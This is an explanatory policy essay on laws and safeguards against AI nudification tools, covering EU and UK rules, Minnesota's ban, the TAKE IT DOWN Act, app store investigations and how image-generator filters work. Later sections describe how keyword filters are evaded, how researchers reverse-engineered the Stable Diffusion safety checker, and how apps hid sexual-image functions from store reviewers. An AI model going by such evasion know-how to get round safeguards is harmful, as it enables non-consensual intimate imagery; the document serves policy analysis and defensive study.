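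Stricter alternatives also have drawbacks. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want apps and general-purpose AI to get consent from every real person depicted in the content they create, with exceptions for art and satire. This standard would be much clearer and would also cover the bikini pictures. But a parent brightening a photo of a school play might need permission from thirty families. The EU asked for proof of consent only for systems intended to make intimate images, so the parent would not need permission, while general-purpose tools are still subject to the vaguer test.

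### Checking safeguards from outside

Even with a clear standard, someone has to check whether a company meets it. An outsider can show that a safeguard fails by getting the system to produce a forbidden picture several times. Showing that a safeguard works is much harder, because a system that refuses ten wordings of a request may still produce the picture for an eleventh. The provider knows far more because it can see how many requests its classifier stopped, how many complaints arrived and how quickly its engineers fixed each gap.

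The AI Office can address some of this because the European Parliament and Council gave it powers to request information, inspect premises and make a company's commitments binding. How well this works will depend on staffing, which the regulation leaves largely to the Commission's budget. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also want providers to keep testing their safeguards and users to have a way to report weaknesses. They would require apps to disclose which model they run on, which outsiders can rarely find out now. A site that ignores the ban would presumably ignore a disclosure rule too, so the gain would come mainly from legitimate apps.

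Testing is harder for child sexual abuse material, because the only way to find out whether a model can be made to produce it is to try, and a successful test creates an illegal image. Fear of prosecution could therefore lead testers to examine this capability less than any other, even though it is the worst.

For adults, testers can get round this by using photos of consenting volunteers or of people who don't exist, since the EU ban covers neither. They have no such option for children, so they need legal permission. Under the EU regulation, the prohibition should not prevent red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, where national law recognises a "without right" defence. This removes an obstacle in the AI Act, but testers still depend on the criminal law of the country where the test takes place.

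Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison, though the official text still shows the offence as not in force. The Act provides defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, when it carries out its online safety functions. The Ofcom defence also covers anyone assisting the regulator, so it can bring in outside experts. The offence for adult images has the same defences.

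A laboratory that wants to test its own model before release needs broader legal permission than an exemption for helping Ofcom. In November 2025 the British government proposed a scheme of authorised testing, in which ministers would designate AI developers and child-protection organisations that could lawfully examine models for this capability. Testing could then happen before the public gets the model, not only after a regulator opens a case. Companies would also lose their best excuse for not knowing what their models can do. The scheme would still need strict rules about who sees the images and when they are destroyed, and independent researchers would also need ministers to designate them.

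### Published weights and those who host them

A provider's duty is hardest to apply to open-weight models. The company behind a hosted assistant can add a classifier overnight, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't take back the copies people have already downloaded, even if they release a safer version.

The EU text partly allows for this. To correct misuse, a provider only has to take measures that are reasonable for its system, and according to the preamble, what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The provider is also not responsible for output that requires "significant technical modification". According to Koever, a person who removes the safeguards from an open model has made a new system and is liable for it. This is close to what AlgorithmWatch asked for. It feared that developers of open models would otherwise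 be held responsible for every misuse by strangers, which would discourage open research and strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market.

It is hard to decide which modifications count as significant. If merely loading a LoRA that someone else has shared counts, a developer can publish a capable model with little legal risk, and responsibility passes to a hobbyist who may be anonymous. If it doesn't, the developer has to foresee what thousands of strangers might add. The legal duty depends heavily on a technical question, namely how long safeguards survive once the weights are public.

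The EU ban also leaves a gap around hosting sites. It addresses those who place a system on the market, put it into service or use it, but doesn't mention sites like Hugging Face or Civitai that store models uploaded by others. The British Act does deal with hosts. A host commits no offence if it didn't know that a file was a generator of fake intimate images, provided it promptly removes the file or disables access once it knows.

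This duty is workable, and it spares a site from having to inspect every upload. But a host that waits for reports can act only on files that someone has already noticed and identified, so it ends up maintaining its own blocklist. Ding and colleagues report that when Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

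## The case for acting on conduct instead of tools

A person has to choose the photo and ask for the fake nude, whether they use a nudifier, an assistant or a model on a home computer. Some critics of tool bans would punish whoever makes or shares the image, get it off the internet quickly and help the person in it, while leaving general-purpose software mostly alone. Such a law doesn't define a tool, so it doesn't go out of date when the capability moves to a new product.

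### What a model can't know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to click, as ordinary work emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model is never given. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

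Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should sit outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, so they do not object to all blocklists. A phishing page is a good target for a blocklist because it has its own address and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to visit it.

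They first treated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an exception to their argument, because they thought a model could identify it as harmful in any context. After a reader objected, they agreed that a model can't determine whether the person in a photo has consented, so it can refuse non-consensual nudes only by refusing all nudes. They still called that a worthwhile trade, because people lose much less when an assistant won't make nudes than when it won't write emails.

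This is a substantial concession to supporters of duties on providers. If a blanket refusal can do more good than harm, the model's inability to verify consent doesn't rule out a safeguard in the model. Whether the refusal is justified depends on how much it burdens everyone else, which is little for full nudity and much more for swimwear. In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argued more generally that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

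Narayanan, Kapoor and other researchers also worked on a way to assess marginal risk, the harm a new model adds beyond what people can already do without it. They found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk for NCII. By their own assessment, then, NCII is one of the cases where it is harder to argue for leaving tools alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in reviewing a user's account history on hosted assistants. One request may be ambiguous, but an investigator who can read several hundred has much better evidence of what the user wants. The risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter people. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had no reliable evidence on how well this worked, because developers published so little. They wanted anyone hosting a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

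The position has since broadened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour combining several defences, of which alignment, or training models to behave as intended, is only one. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected, to become central. For sexual deepfakes, that would presumably mean police who investigate, platforms that remove images promptly and support for victims that doesn't depend on finding the culprit.

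### Tool bans and free speech

Minnesota has passed both kinds of law, and its experience shows why civil libertarians tend to prefer rules about conduct. About ten years ago the state made it a crime to share private sexual images without consent. Its supreme court upheld the law in 2020 under strict scrutiny, a test that requires a limit on speech to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

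Masnick (2026) explains in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the law survived because it was narrow. Prosecutors had to show that the defendant shared the image intentionally and without consent, and knew or should have known that the subject expected privacy. Seven exemptions protected people such as patients seeking treatment, journalists and scientists.

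Minnesota's new ban on nudification, HF 1606, has few of these limits. Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues in Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) that it would apply even if users edited pictures of themselves or a consenting partner. The state counts the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being" as intimate parts, so Brown thinks the ban could cover a swimsuit selfie or a picture of a shirtless man. The ban also has no exception for realistic satire, art or journalism.

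A company can be fined up to $500,000 each time it lets someone use such a service. The legal scholar Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes this as strict liability, meaning the company's intentions don't matter. A cautious company might refuse every edit that shows more skin, even for a clothing shop or a medical textbook.

xAI sued to overturn the ban in July. According to the Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*, the company accepted that the state had an interest in banning the distribution of fake nudes without consent. It objected that the law also covered images with consent and gave no protection to companies that tried to prevent abuse.

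In September a district judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, partly because xAI had waited too long to ask. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the state had an interest in "curbing the generation of those images". On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

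Civil-liberties groups are divided. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported the bill in *HF 1606* (2026), saying that penalties on the owners of websites and software would deter them from offering nudification. Many of the objections also depend on Minnesota's wording. The EU ban, with its exceptions for consent and adequate safeguards, avoids most of them. Minnesota's troubles are therefore a better argument for drafting carefully than for rejecting all duties on providers.

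### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

The main American federal law on these images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, regulates publication. Since 19 May 2025 it has been a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is authentic or synthetic, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, explain. Platforms had another year to prepare for their own duties, which cover websites, apps and online services that give users a place to post content. The removal process works like this:

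1. The platform provides a clear way to request removal.
2. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a valid request.
3. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows about.
4. If it fails, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The platform faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

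The victim doesn't have to find out who made the picture or with what software, which is a large advantage over suing a nudifier. But the duty to remove copies covers only identical ones. The National Law Review notes that the FTC recommends fingerprinting removed images so platforms can catch them if they reappear. An abuser can get around this by generating another picture from the same photo, and the victim must then find and report that one too.

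There is still little evidence on how the Act has worked. The FTC sent reminders to major platforms on 11 May 2026, and later that month it warned 12 nudifiers, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In September it published advice for victims whose requests had gone unanswered, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). None of this shows how many images platforms removed, how quickly they did so or how many of those images were lawful.

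The letters to nudifiers also show the limits of applying the removal duty to a tool. They demanded a way for victims to request removal, but a nudifier could satisfy that duty by adding a form and answering every request within 48 hours, while continuing to make pictures.

### Objections to fast removal

Many civil libertarians who dislike tool bans also dislike this system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the system threatens free expression, privacy and due process "without meaningfully addressing the problem it was crafted to solve". A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, whereas a wrongful removal mostly harms the person who posted it. Because the platform has only two days to decide, it has good reason to remove anything doubtful.

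The free-speech organisation FIRE warns that subjective terms such as "humiliating" and "degrading" could lead platforms to remove family beach photos, sports team pictures or images of injuries and scars. Platforms also can't inspect encrypted private messages, and EFF fears that some would abandon encryption to monitor what users send.

In 2025, even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, called the removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counter-productive for victims, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. Anyone can file a false complaint to get someone else's lawful content removed, and many false complaints would presumably slow down the real ones. Penalizing knowingly false reports and giving the person who posted the image a quick appeal would solve part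 of this problem without lengthening the deadline.

EFF would rather build on criminal law. It points out that 48 states already have laws against distributing nonconsensual intimate imagery, in addition to older laws on harassment, defamation and extortion. This approach would do much less damage to other people's speech, but it depends on police identifying the poster. When the poster is anonymous or abroad, removal may be the only help a victim gets.

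### What the audits of parliamentarians found

If laws against making or sharing deepfakes deter people, countries with such laws might have fewer deepfakes of politicians. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a brief for the think tank Agora Digital, Shultz (2026) looked for this pattern. Shultz searched 160 websites between 16 and 20 July for the names of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments across the EU, using the method later applied to the European Parliament. As a check, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Only seven matched, all of them names shared with real adult performers.

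The search found 138 women (about one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500) who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. "Associated" includes gateway pages and search records whose original page is gone. For eight of the nine men, Shultz found only such records.

Members from countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than the others, after adjusting for differences such as gender, age and political prominence. Shultz attributes this to poor enforcement. But the finding is a correlation from a single week, and the laws are recent (France's dates from 2024 and Italy's from October 2025), so pictures posted before they passed may still be online. Some countries may also have passed laws because their politicians were already frequent targets. The sample included only 147 exposed members, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate effect.

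The victim and the abuser may also live in different countries. If a man in Canada makes a fake nude of an Italian minister, Italian law may have little practical effect on him, so Italy could deter every potential abuser at home and still see little change in this measure. Conduct laws are more likely to work when a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate, because the school and police can often identify him, but an audit of parliamentarians can't test whether the laws work in those cases.

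The audits give clearer evidence about removal. Authorities seized CFAKE, a large deepfake site, in June 2026, but more than a month later Google still showed 47 records from it for the names in the September audit. When Shultz and colleagues searched for members of the European Parliament in late September, ten still had results from CFAKE, and 26 had results from any seized site. The links no longer lead to the pictures, but anyone who searches for a politician's name can still find it associated with these sites.

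Under EU data protection law, a person can ask a search engine to remove such results, but only for individual web addresses. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a domain once authorities have seized it. This would be an unusually safe domain blocklist, since a seized site has no legitimate visitors.

Shortly before the September audit came out, Manhattan prosecutors seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 parliamentarians. Acting against distributors worked in this case, though copies may turn up elsewhere.

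### When making the picture is already the harm

Removal can't begin until a picture is online, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban concerns publishing, so neither applies to someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. How much this matters depends on whether the harm lies in making the image or in how someone uses it. Brown, writing in Reason, says the behaviour to stop is stripping people without consent and then sharing the images to harass or embarrass them, or passing them off as real. On that view, the law has little reason to act against a picture that nobody else sees.

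Many survivors disagree. RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026) describes survivors who had campaigned since early 2025 for a law to prevent the images from being made. A woman who discovers such a picture on a colleague's phone has good reason to feel wronged even if he hasn't shared it, and she can't be sure that he won't.

Conduct laws can cover this by making creation an offence, as Texas has done for individuals. The offence is hard to detect, because the victim often doesn't know about the picture and so can't complain.

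The provider of a hosted assistant can find out how people use it, because it has their requests. MPR News reports that xAI has begun suing people it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images without consent. The company has an obvious interest in blaming its users, but the suits show that a provider can pursue people for making images.

The number of images is a bigger obstacle. Shultz cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate that Grok generated three million sexualised images in January 2026, and considers it nearly impossible to prosecute every case. Prosecutors could concentrate on the heaviest users and hope to deter the rest, but there would have been far fewer cases to investigate if Grok had refused the requests.

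When someone runs a model at home, no provider has a record of the requests. If that person illegally creates an image, the offence may be discovered only if they share the image, tell someone or have a device searched for another reason. Courts can still punish them, even if nobody can identify or withdraw the model.

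## Can app stores recognise the tools they ban?

Apple's App Store and Google Play, where most phone users get their apps, both ban nudifiers. But one research group checked in January, April and October 2026, and each time it found dozens of apps that could undress a woman in a photo. Blocking should work there if it works anywhere, because Apple and Google inspect each app before the public can download it. They also run the search that leads people to it, sell adverts beside the results and take a share of what users pay.

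### What a store checks

Before an app goes on sale, the developer sends the store a working copy with a name, a description, screenshots and answers to questions about its content. Reviewers check these against the store's rules. The Tech Transparency Project's April report, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, quotes the rules that applied at the time. Google prohibited apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", so a face-swapping app can pass this test by not making such a claim. Apple's guidelines did not specifically mention non-consensual intimate imagery, so a reviewer had to apply its bans on pornographic material and on apps that were "just plain creepy" to nudifiers.

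A reviewer also sees the app only as it is on the day of the review. Many AI apps do little more than load web pages or call models on the developer's server, and the developer can change those after approval without sending the app back for review.

Age ratings depend even more on the developer. Google's spokesman said the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play, but the coalition works from a questionnaire that the developer fills in. Apple also relies on developers' descriptions of their own apps. If a developer doesn't mention nudity, the app can be rated suitable for children, and parental controls based on that rating will allow it.

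A search block is a keyword blocklist, so the apps stay in the store and can still appear in searches for other terms. Removing an app is stronger because it stops new downloads, but someone has to find the app first.

### The January and April investigations

In January, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. The project is a research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026), and some of the app names came from a list that CNBC shared. Android Authority reported that 38 of the apps were in both stores, for a total of 64 different apps. Apple had rated some of the apps suitable for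 four-year-olds, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*.

In April, to test how people find such apps, the researchers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone and searched for seven terms, including "nudify", "undress", "deepfake" and "face swap". They downloaded the first ten results for each term, including adverts, and tried the apps on AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. Of the 46 different apps in Apple's results, 18 could show the woman nude or scantily clad. On Google Play, 20 of 49 could. The researchers used only free features, so they may have missed some apps that do this only for paying customers.

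The stores also helped people find these apps. Autocomplete suggested search terms that led to more of them. In three searches of Apple's store, the top result was an advert for one, and Apple sells and places those adverts.

Few of the apps looked like nudifiers from the outside. One that Apple returned for "nudify" called itself a fashion editor and promised users their perfect appearance. A reviewer reading the listing would have had little reason to reject it. But Apple's search system had connected the app with the word, perhaps through keywords the developer supplied or through what earlier users chose after typing it. Searching was therefore a fairly good way to find nudifiers, since about four in ten of the apps returned failed the researchers' test. Apple's own staff could have run the same searches and tests.

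### Blocked words and ordinary words

By the third investigation, both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Apple also blocked "AI NSFW" (not safe for work, meaning sexual content). All five terms had returned results in April.

For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published on 19 October, researchers created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts, all for a 13-year-old American boy, and turned on parental controls for one of each. They searched for the same 14 terms from every account, then downloaded and tested the first 15 apps from each search. The terms included the blocked words and ordinary ones such as "AI photo editor", "face swap", "AI clothes", "AI try on" and "AI video generator".

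The four accounts found 135 different nudifying apps. The blocked words returned nothing, so these apps must have come up under the remaining terms. A few of those terms, such as "adult AI", suggest sexual content, but most are words anyone might type to find a photo or video editor.

EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the Apple account without parental controls reached 61 nudifying apps through nine unblocked search terms. At 15 results per term, those searches could return at most 135 different apps (by coincidence, the same number as the total in the title). By a rough calculation, then, at least 45% of the different apps returned could do what Apple says it prohibits, on the researchers' definition. The equivalent Google account reached 47 apps through ten unblocked terms, a minimum of 31%. In April, when the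 explicit words still worked, the figures were 39% for Apple and 41% for Google. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers also paid for some features in October. Still, a teenager could clearly find nudifying apps after the stores blocked the explicit words.

Blocking search terms may stop someone who knows only the word "undress" and gives up when the search returns nothing. It also removes an easy way for outsiders to find the apps. Apple and Google can presumably still see what their systems would have returned for a blocked word, and could use those results as a list of apps to test.

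A face-swapping app's ordinary purpose is a poor guide to whether it can make fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of these apps by hand for a working paper that Indicator reported on. Of these, 109 could make fake nudes without the subject's consent, and another 16 refused only some attempts. Most of the developers probably didn't set out to sell a nudifier, but an app that can put any face on any body will also put one on a naked body unless someone adds a check.

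### Parental controls

With parental controls on, the Apple account reached 24 nudifying apps, compared with 61 without them. The Google account reached 51 with controls on and 47 without. Neither company suggested turning on the controls when the researchers set up the accounts.

The researchers played both the child and the parent, and approved a download when the app's rating allowed a 13-year-old to have it. The test therefore shows that a parent who trusts the rating can unknowingly approve a nudifier, not that a boy can get past a parent who says no. Some of these apps were rated for children of four or nine, according to Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026).

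The linked parental accounts also received no alert when the researchers bought paid features with gift cards. Apple said the purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating. These findings don't show how many real teenagers use the apps, or how many use them to make pictures of their classmates.

### Where 5.5 billion downloads came from

Estimated downloads of these apps rose almost eightfold between January and October. All the estimates come from AppMagic, which analyses the app market. 9to5Mac's *Report claims App Store hosts widespread nonconsensual AI undressing apps* gives the January totals.

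| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers found the apps | Partly from a list shared by CNBC | First 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms, on four teenage accounts |
| Nudifying apps | 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | 20 on Google Play, 18 on Apple's store | 135 different apps across both |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
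| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals reported | More than two dozen by each store | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | 25 by Apple, 6 by Google |

This overall growth does not show a boom in nudification. The October list had about twice as many different apps as the January one. At January's average downloads per app, it would have totalled about 1.5 billion downloads. But its apps averaged about 41 million downloads each, compared with 11 million in January, and earned roughly 16 times as much per app.

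Some of the difference will be new downloads since January, but most of it probably comes from the choice of search terms. "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator" bring up some of the most popular software in the stores. Radar Digital confirms that the list included conventional photo editors and points out that the totals cover every use of an app. An editor downloaded years ago to remove red eyes from a photo therefore counts towards the 5.5 billion. The total doesn't show what share of downloads came from such editors or how many led to a fake nude.

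The count also depends on how a nudifier is defined. The researchers included apps that could put a woman in a bikini or lingerie as well as those that could show her naked, and did not specify how many of the 135 could produce nude images. Apple disputes the wider definition. Its spokesman told the Guardian that some of the apps were conventional editing tools with legitimate and widely used features.

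Some developers make the same argument. Kindroid, which lets users create an AI companion from a photo of anyone, refused the April researchers' request for a topless picture but made one of the woman in a bikini. The company said its filter was working as designed and that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". The woman might still object, because she didn't agree to the bikini picture either. But if a store removed every app that can make such a picture, it would lose much of its photo-editing section, including the virtual fitting rooms that the EU's legislators wanted to protect.

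The October figures therefore show that a large share of ordinary image editors can make sexual pictures of real people, but they are much weaker evidence that people use them this way. The stores' rules and ratings hadn't kept such apps away from a 13-year-old.

### What removal achieves

Apple and Google removed apps after each investigation, usually once journalists or researchers had given them the names. By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the 135 apps from the third investigation and Google had removed six, less than a quarter in total. The companies may have decided that any general editors among the remaining apps broke no rule.

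The removed apps kept working on the researchers' phones. A store can withdraw a listing without deleting the copies people already have, and the developer or a supplier owns the servers that process the pictures. For a tool with millions of users, removal mostly affects people who haven't yet found it.

Pressure from a store can also lead a developer to change an app. The January researchers found that DreamFace could make a clothed woman topless and that RemakeFace could put her face on a topless body. When they tried again for the April report, both apps would show her in a bikini at most. Another developer, whose face-swapping app Apple had advertised, said it hadn't known about the problem and had added safeguards. The researchers didn't retest every app, but these small examples suggest that some developers will add a filter to keep their place in the store. That does more for the people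 in the photos than closing one app and leaving its users to find another.

### Apps that change after approval

Some developers deliberately hide what their apps do. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, describes an investigation by the nonprofit AI Forensics into an app that offered new hairstyles and outfits on Google Play. People who installed it directly from the store got those functions, but those who arrived through an advert on Meta's platforms could get a different interface for making sexual images, loaded from the web inside the same app. A reviewer who opens the app from the store therefore never sees that interface.

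AI Forensics used the settings of related websites to find 444 app records. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the trail led to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong. The researchers also found more than 84,000 adverts since January that matched the network's pattern.

The 444 records are a cumulative count, and as far as anyone knows, the apps were never all on sale at once. On 11 September, 27 of them were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store. Sherman (2026) overlooks this in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* when she writes in December that the two companies still host a network of over 400 apps. Sherman is campaign director of UltraViolet, a women's rights group that wants legal action against both stores.

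AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the web addresses involved. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had replaced the web content afterwards. Google had removed most of the related apps before WIRED contacted it.

The addresses were more useful to Apple than the apps' names, because a pet-portrait app and a hairstyling app can load the same hidden page. A domain blocklist can catch both if the store continues to check which addresses apps contact after it approves them. The store would also have to open apps through their adverts, as customers do.

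This kind of inspection is expensive, but both companies can afford it, and their commission on sales gives them a financial incentive not to inspect closely. The Tech Transparency Project found the banned function in dozens of apps just by installing them and testing them on AI-generated photos. For apps that don't hide the function, a store could run much the same test before approval and repeat it every few months.

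### San Francisco's letters and Apple's new rules

On 16 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, who had earlier sued the owners of nudifier websites, sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google remove five. According to TechSpot, the developers advertised most of them as face-swapping tools, but Chiu's investigators found that the apps could also make fake nudes or put a person's face on an explicit image. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that the companies had 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers.

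Chiu accused Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales by hosting the apps, processing the payments and keeping a share. He probably emphasised payments because American law gives platforms broad protection for content that other people supply, and his argument concerns what the companies do themselves.

*Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple had removed several apps within two days. A letter from a city attorney is faster than a lawsuit against an overseas operator, but the letter named only 13 apps, and the researchers still found 135 that autumn. The demand to cut ties with developers may matter more in the long run, because a developer who loses an account can't just upload the same app under another name. The developer could still open a new account through another company.

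In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition of 55 groups that asked state attorneys general to sue both companies. In November, US senators warned Apple and other technology companies to crack down on these apps or face action by Congress, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple after teen access to AI* (2026).

Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the third investigation. The new wording prohibits apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and requires apps to prevent and remove it. Apple also tightened its rule against hidden or dormant features, which now clearly covers apps that conceal their purpose during review and reveal it after approval.

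The rule on hidden features should be easier to enforce. Apple can compare what an app showed the reviewer with what it shows customers, and remove the developer for the deception without deciding whether a general editor counts as a nudifier. The rule on intimate imagery is a clear improvement on a ban on creepy apps, but a reviewer can't tell from a photo whether the person consented. Apple will therefore have to decide which pictures an app must refuse to make of anyone, and its comments to the Guardian suggest that pictures of people in bikinis won't be among them.

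### Grok and the limits of removal

After Grok produced sexualised images of women and children on X, Apple and Google came under pressure to remove the Grok and X apps from their stores. Grok is a much harder case than a face-swapping app with one dubious function. It also answers questions, writes code and makes other kinds of pictures, so removing it would take a useful app away from people who had done nothing wrong. Both they and the abusers could still open Grok's website in a phone's browser. Google would also face an uncomfortable comparison with its own assistant, Gemini, which people had used to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis.

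Both stores still offered Grok in December 2026, according to Sherman. But when the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok apps for its April report, both the iPhone and Android versions refused to undress women in uploaded photos, and the researchers left them out of their count. The risk of losing access to millions of phones may have encouraged xAI to tighten its safeguards, though the company also faced investigations and lawsuits that may have contributed.

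In the same investigation, a search for "undress" in Apple's app store returned a small chatbot app from a developer in Tokyo. The app warned users that xAI might process their images, then made a topless picture of the woman in the researchers' photo. The developer said he used Grok to generate images and had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating from 16 to 18, but kept using Grok.

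Apple could have inspected both apps and found that one refused and the other complied, although both relied on xAI's technology. It can remove the small app or make its developer add a filter. But it has no similar control over the service xAI provides to other developers, who can build the same function into apps Apple has yet to review.

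## Can a filter pick out abusive requests by their words?

An app store never receives what people type into an app, but the provider of the underlying model does. When the Tokyo developer's chatbot used Grok to make pictures, xAI could have checked each request, the uploaded photo and the result. The simplest check is a list of forbidden words, but it is also the weakest. After Apple and Google blocked searches for "nudify", nudifying apps still came up under more ordinary terms. Large providers now have much better filters. How much these help depends on how hard users try to get past them and on how rare abuse is.

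### From word lists to classifiers

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which blocks any request containing an exact match. Anyone who reads the list can see why a request was blocked, but changing one letter of a listed word is enough to get past it.

Fuzzy matching allows for small differences in spelling. A common method counts how many letters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. If a filter for "undress" allows one change, it catches "undres". If it allows two, it also blocks "address", which differs only in its first two letters. Looser matching catches more misspellings but also blocks more innocent words, and it still misses a request that uses a different word.

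A filter can compare meanings instead of letters by using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model calculates for a text or picture. Training gives related things similar numbers, so "doctor" and "physician" end up close together despite their different spellings. The filter treats embeddings as arrows and compares two of them, a and b, by the angle between them, usually using the cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). This score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which usually means the contents have little in common. The developer chooses some forbidden concepts, and the filter blocks anything whose similarity to one of them is too high.

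A developer can go beyond a word list by training a classifier on examples of allowed and forbidden requests, often many thousands. The classifier can check the input (the prompt and any uploaded photo), the output, or both together. It produces a score, and the system refuses if the score reaches a threshold the developer sets. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent requests. Nobody can read a classifier the way they can read a word list, so its mistakes are harder to predict.

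### The banned placenta

In early 2023, the image generator Midjourney blocked a request for a picture of a placenta. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, had wanted a fun picture for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ (The Intercept, 2023). She then found other banned words, including "fallopian tubes", "cervix", "urethra" and "mammary glands", and sent them to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, blocked "abortion pills".

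Midjourney banned words about the reproductive system to stop people making pornographic or shocking pictures, and it meant the ban to be temporary, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023). In some cases it also temporarily locked out people who typed a banned word. People looking for pornography rarely use terms like "fallopian tubes", so the list probably hindered medical illustrators more than the users Midjourney wanted to stop.

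A company can delete "placenta" from its blocklist after a complaint, but "breast" is harder to deal with because cancer charities and pornographers both use the word.

### How Stable Diffusion's safety checker worked

Stable Diffusion's public release in 2022 came with a filter based on embeddings. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did:

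1. The model makes a picture from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, calculates an embedding of the picture.
3. The checker measures the cosine similarity between this embedding and the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts.
4. If the similarity to any concept exceeds the threshold for that concept, the checker blacks out the picture.

Three more embeddings represented "special care" concepts. If an image was close to one of them, the checker lowered all 17 thresholds, which made it stricter.

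This improved on a word list because the checker did not use the prompt. Replacing a blocked word with a synonym did not help a user if the resulting picture was the same.

The developers had published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues calculated embeddings for a long list of candidate words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three special-care concepts were depictions of children. The checker did not cover violence, even against children. The Stable Diffusion team said it had hidden the words to spare users from explicit material, but this also left app developers who relied on the checker with no easy way to learn what it missed.

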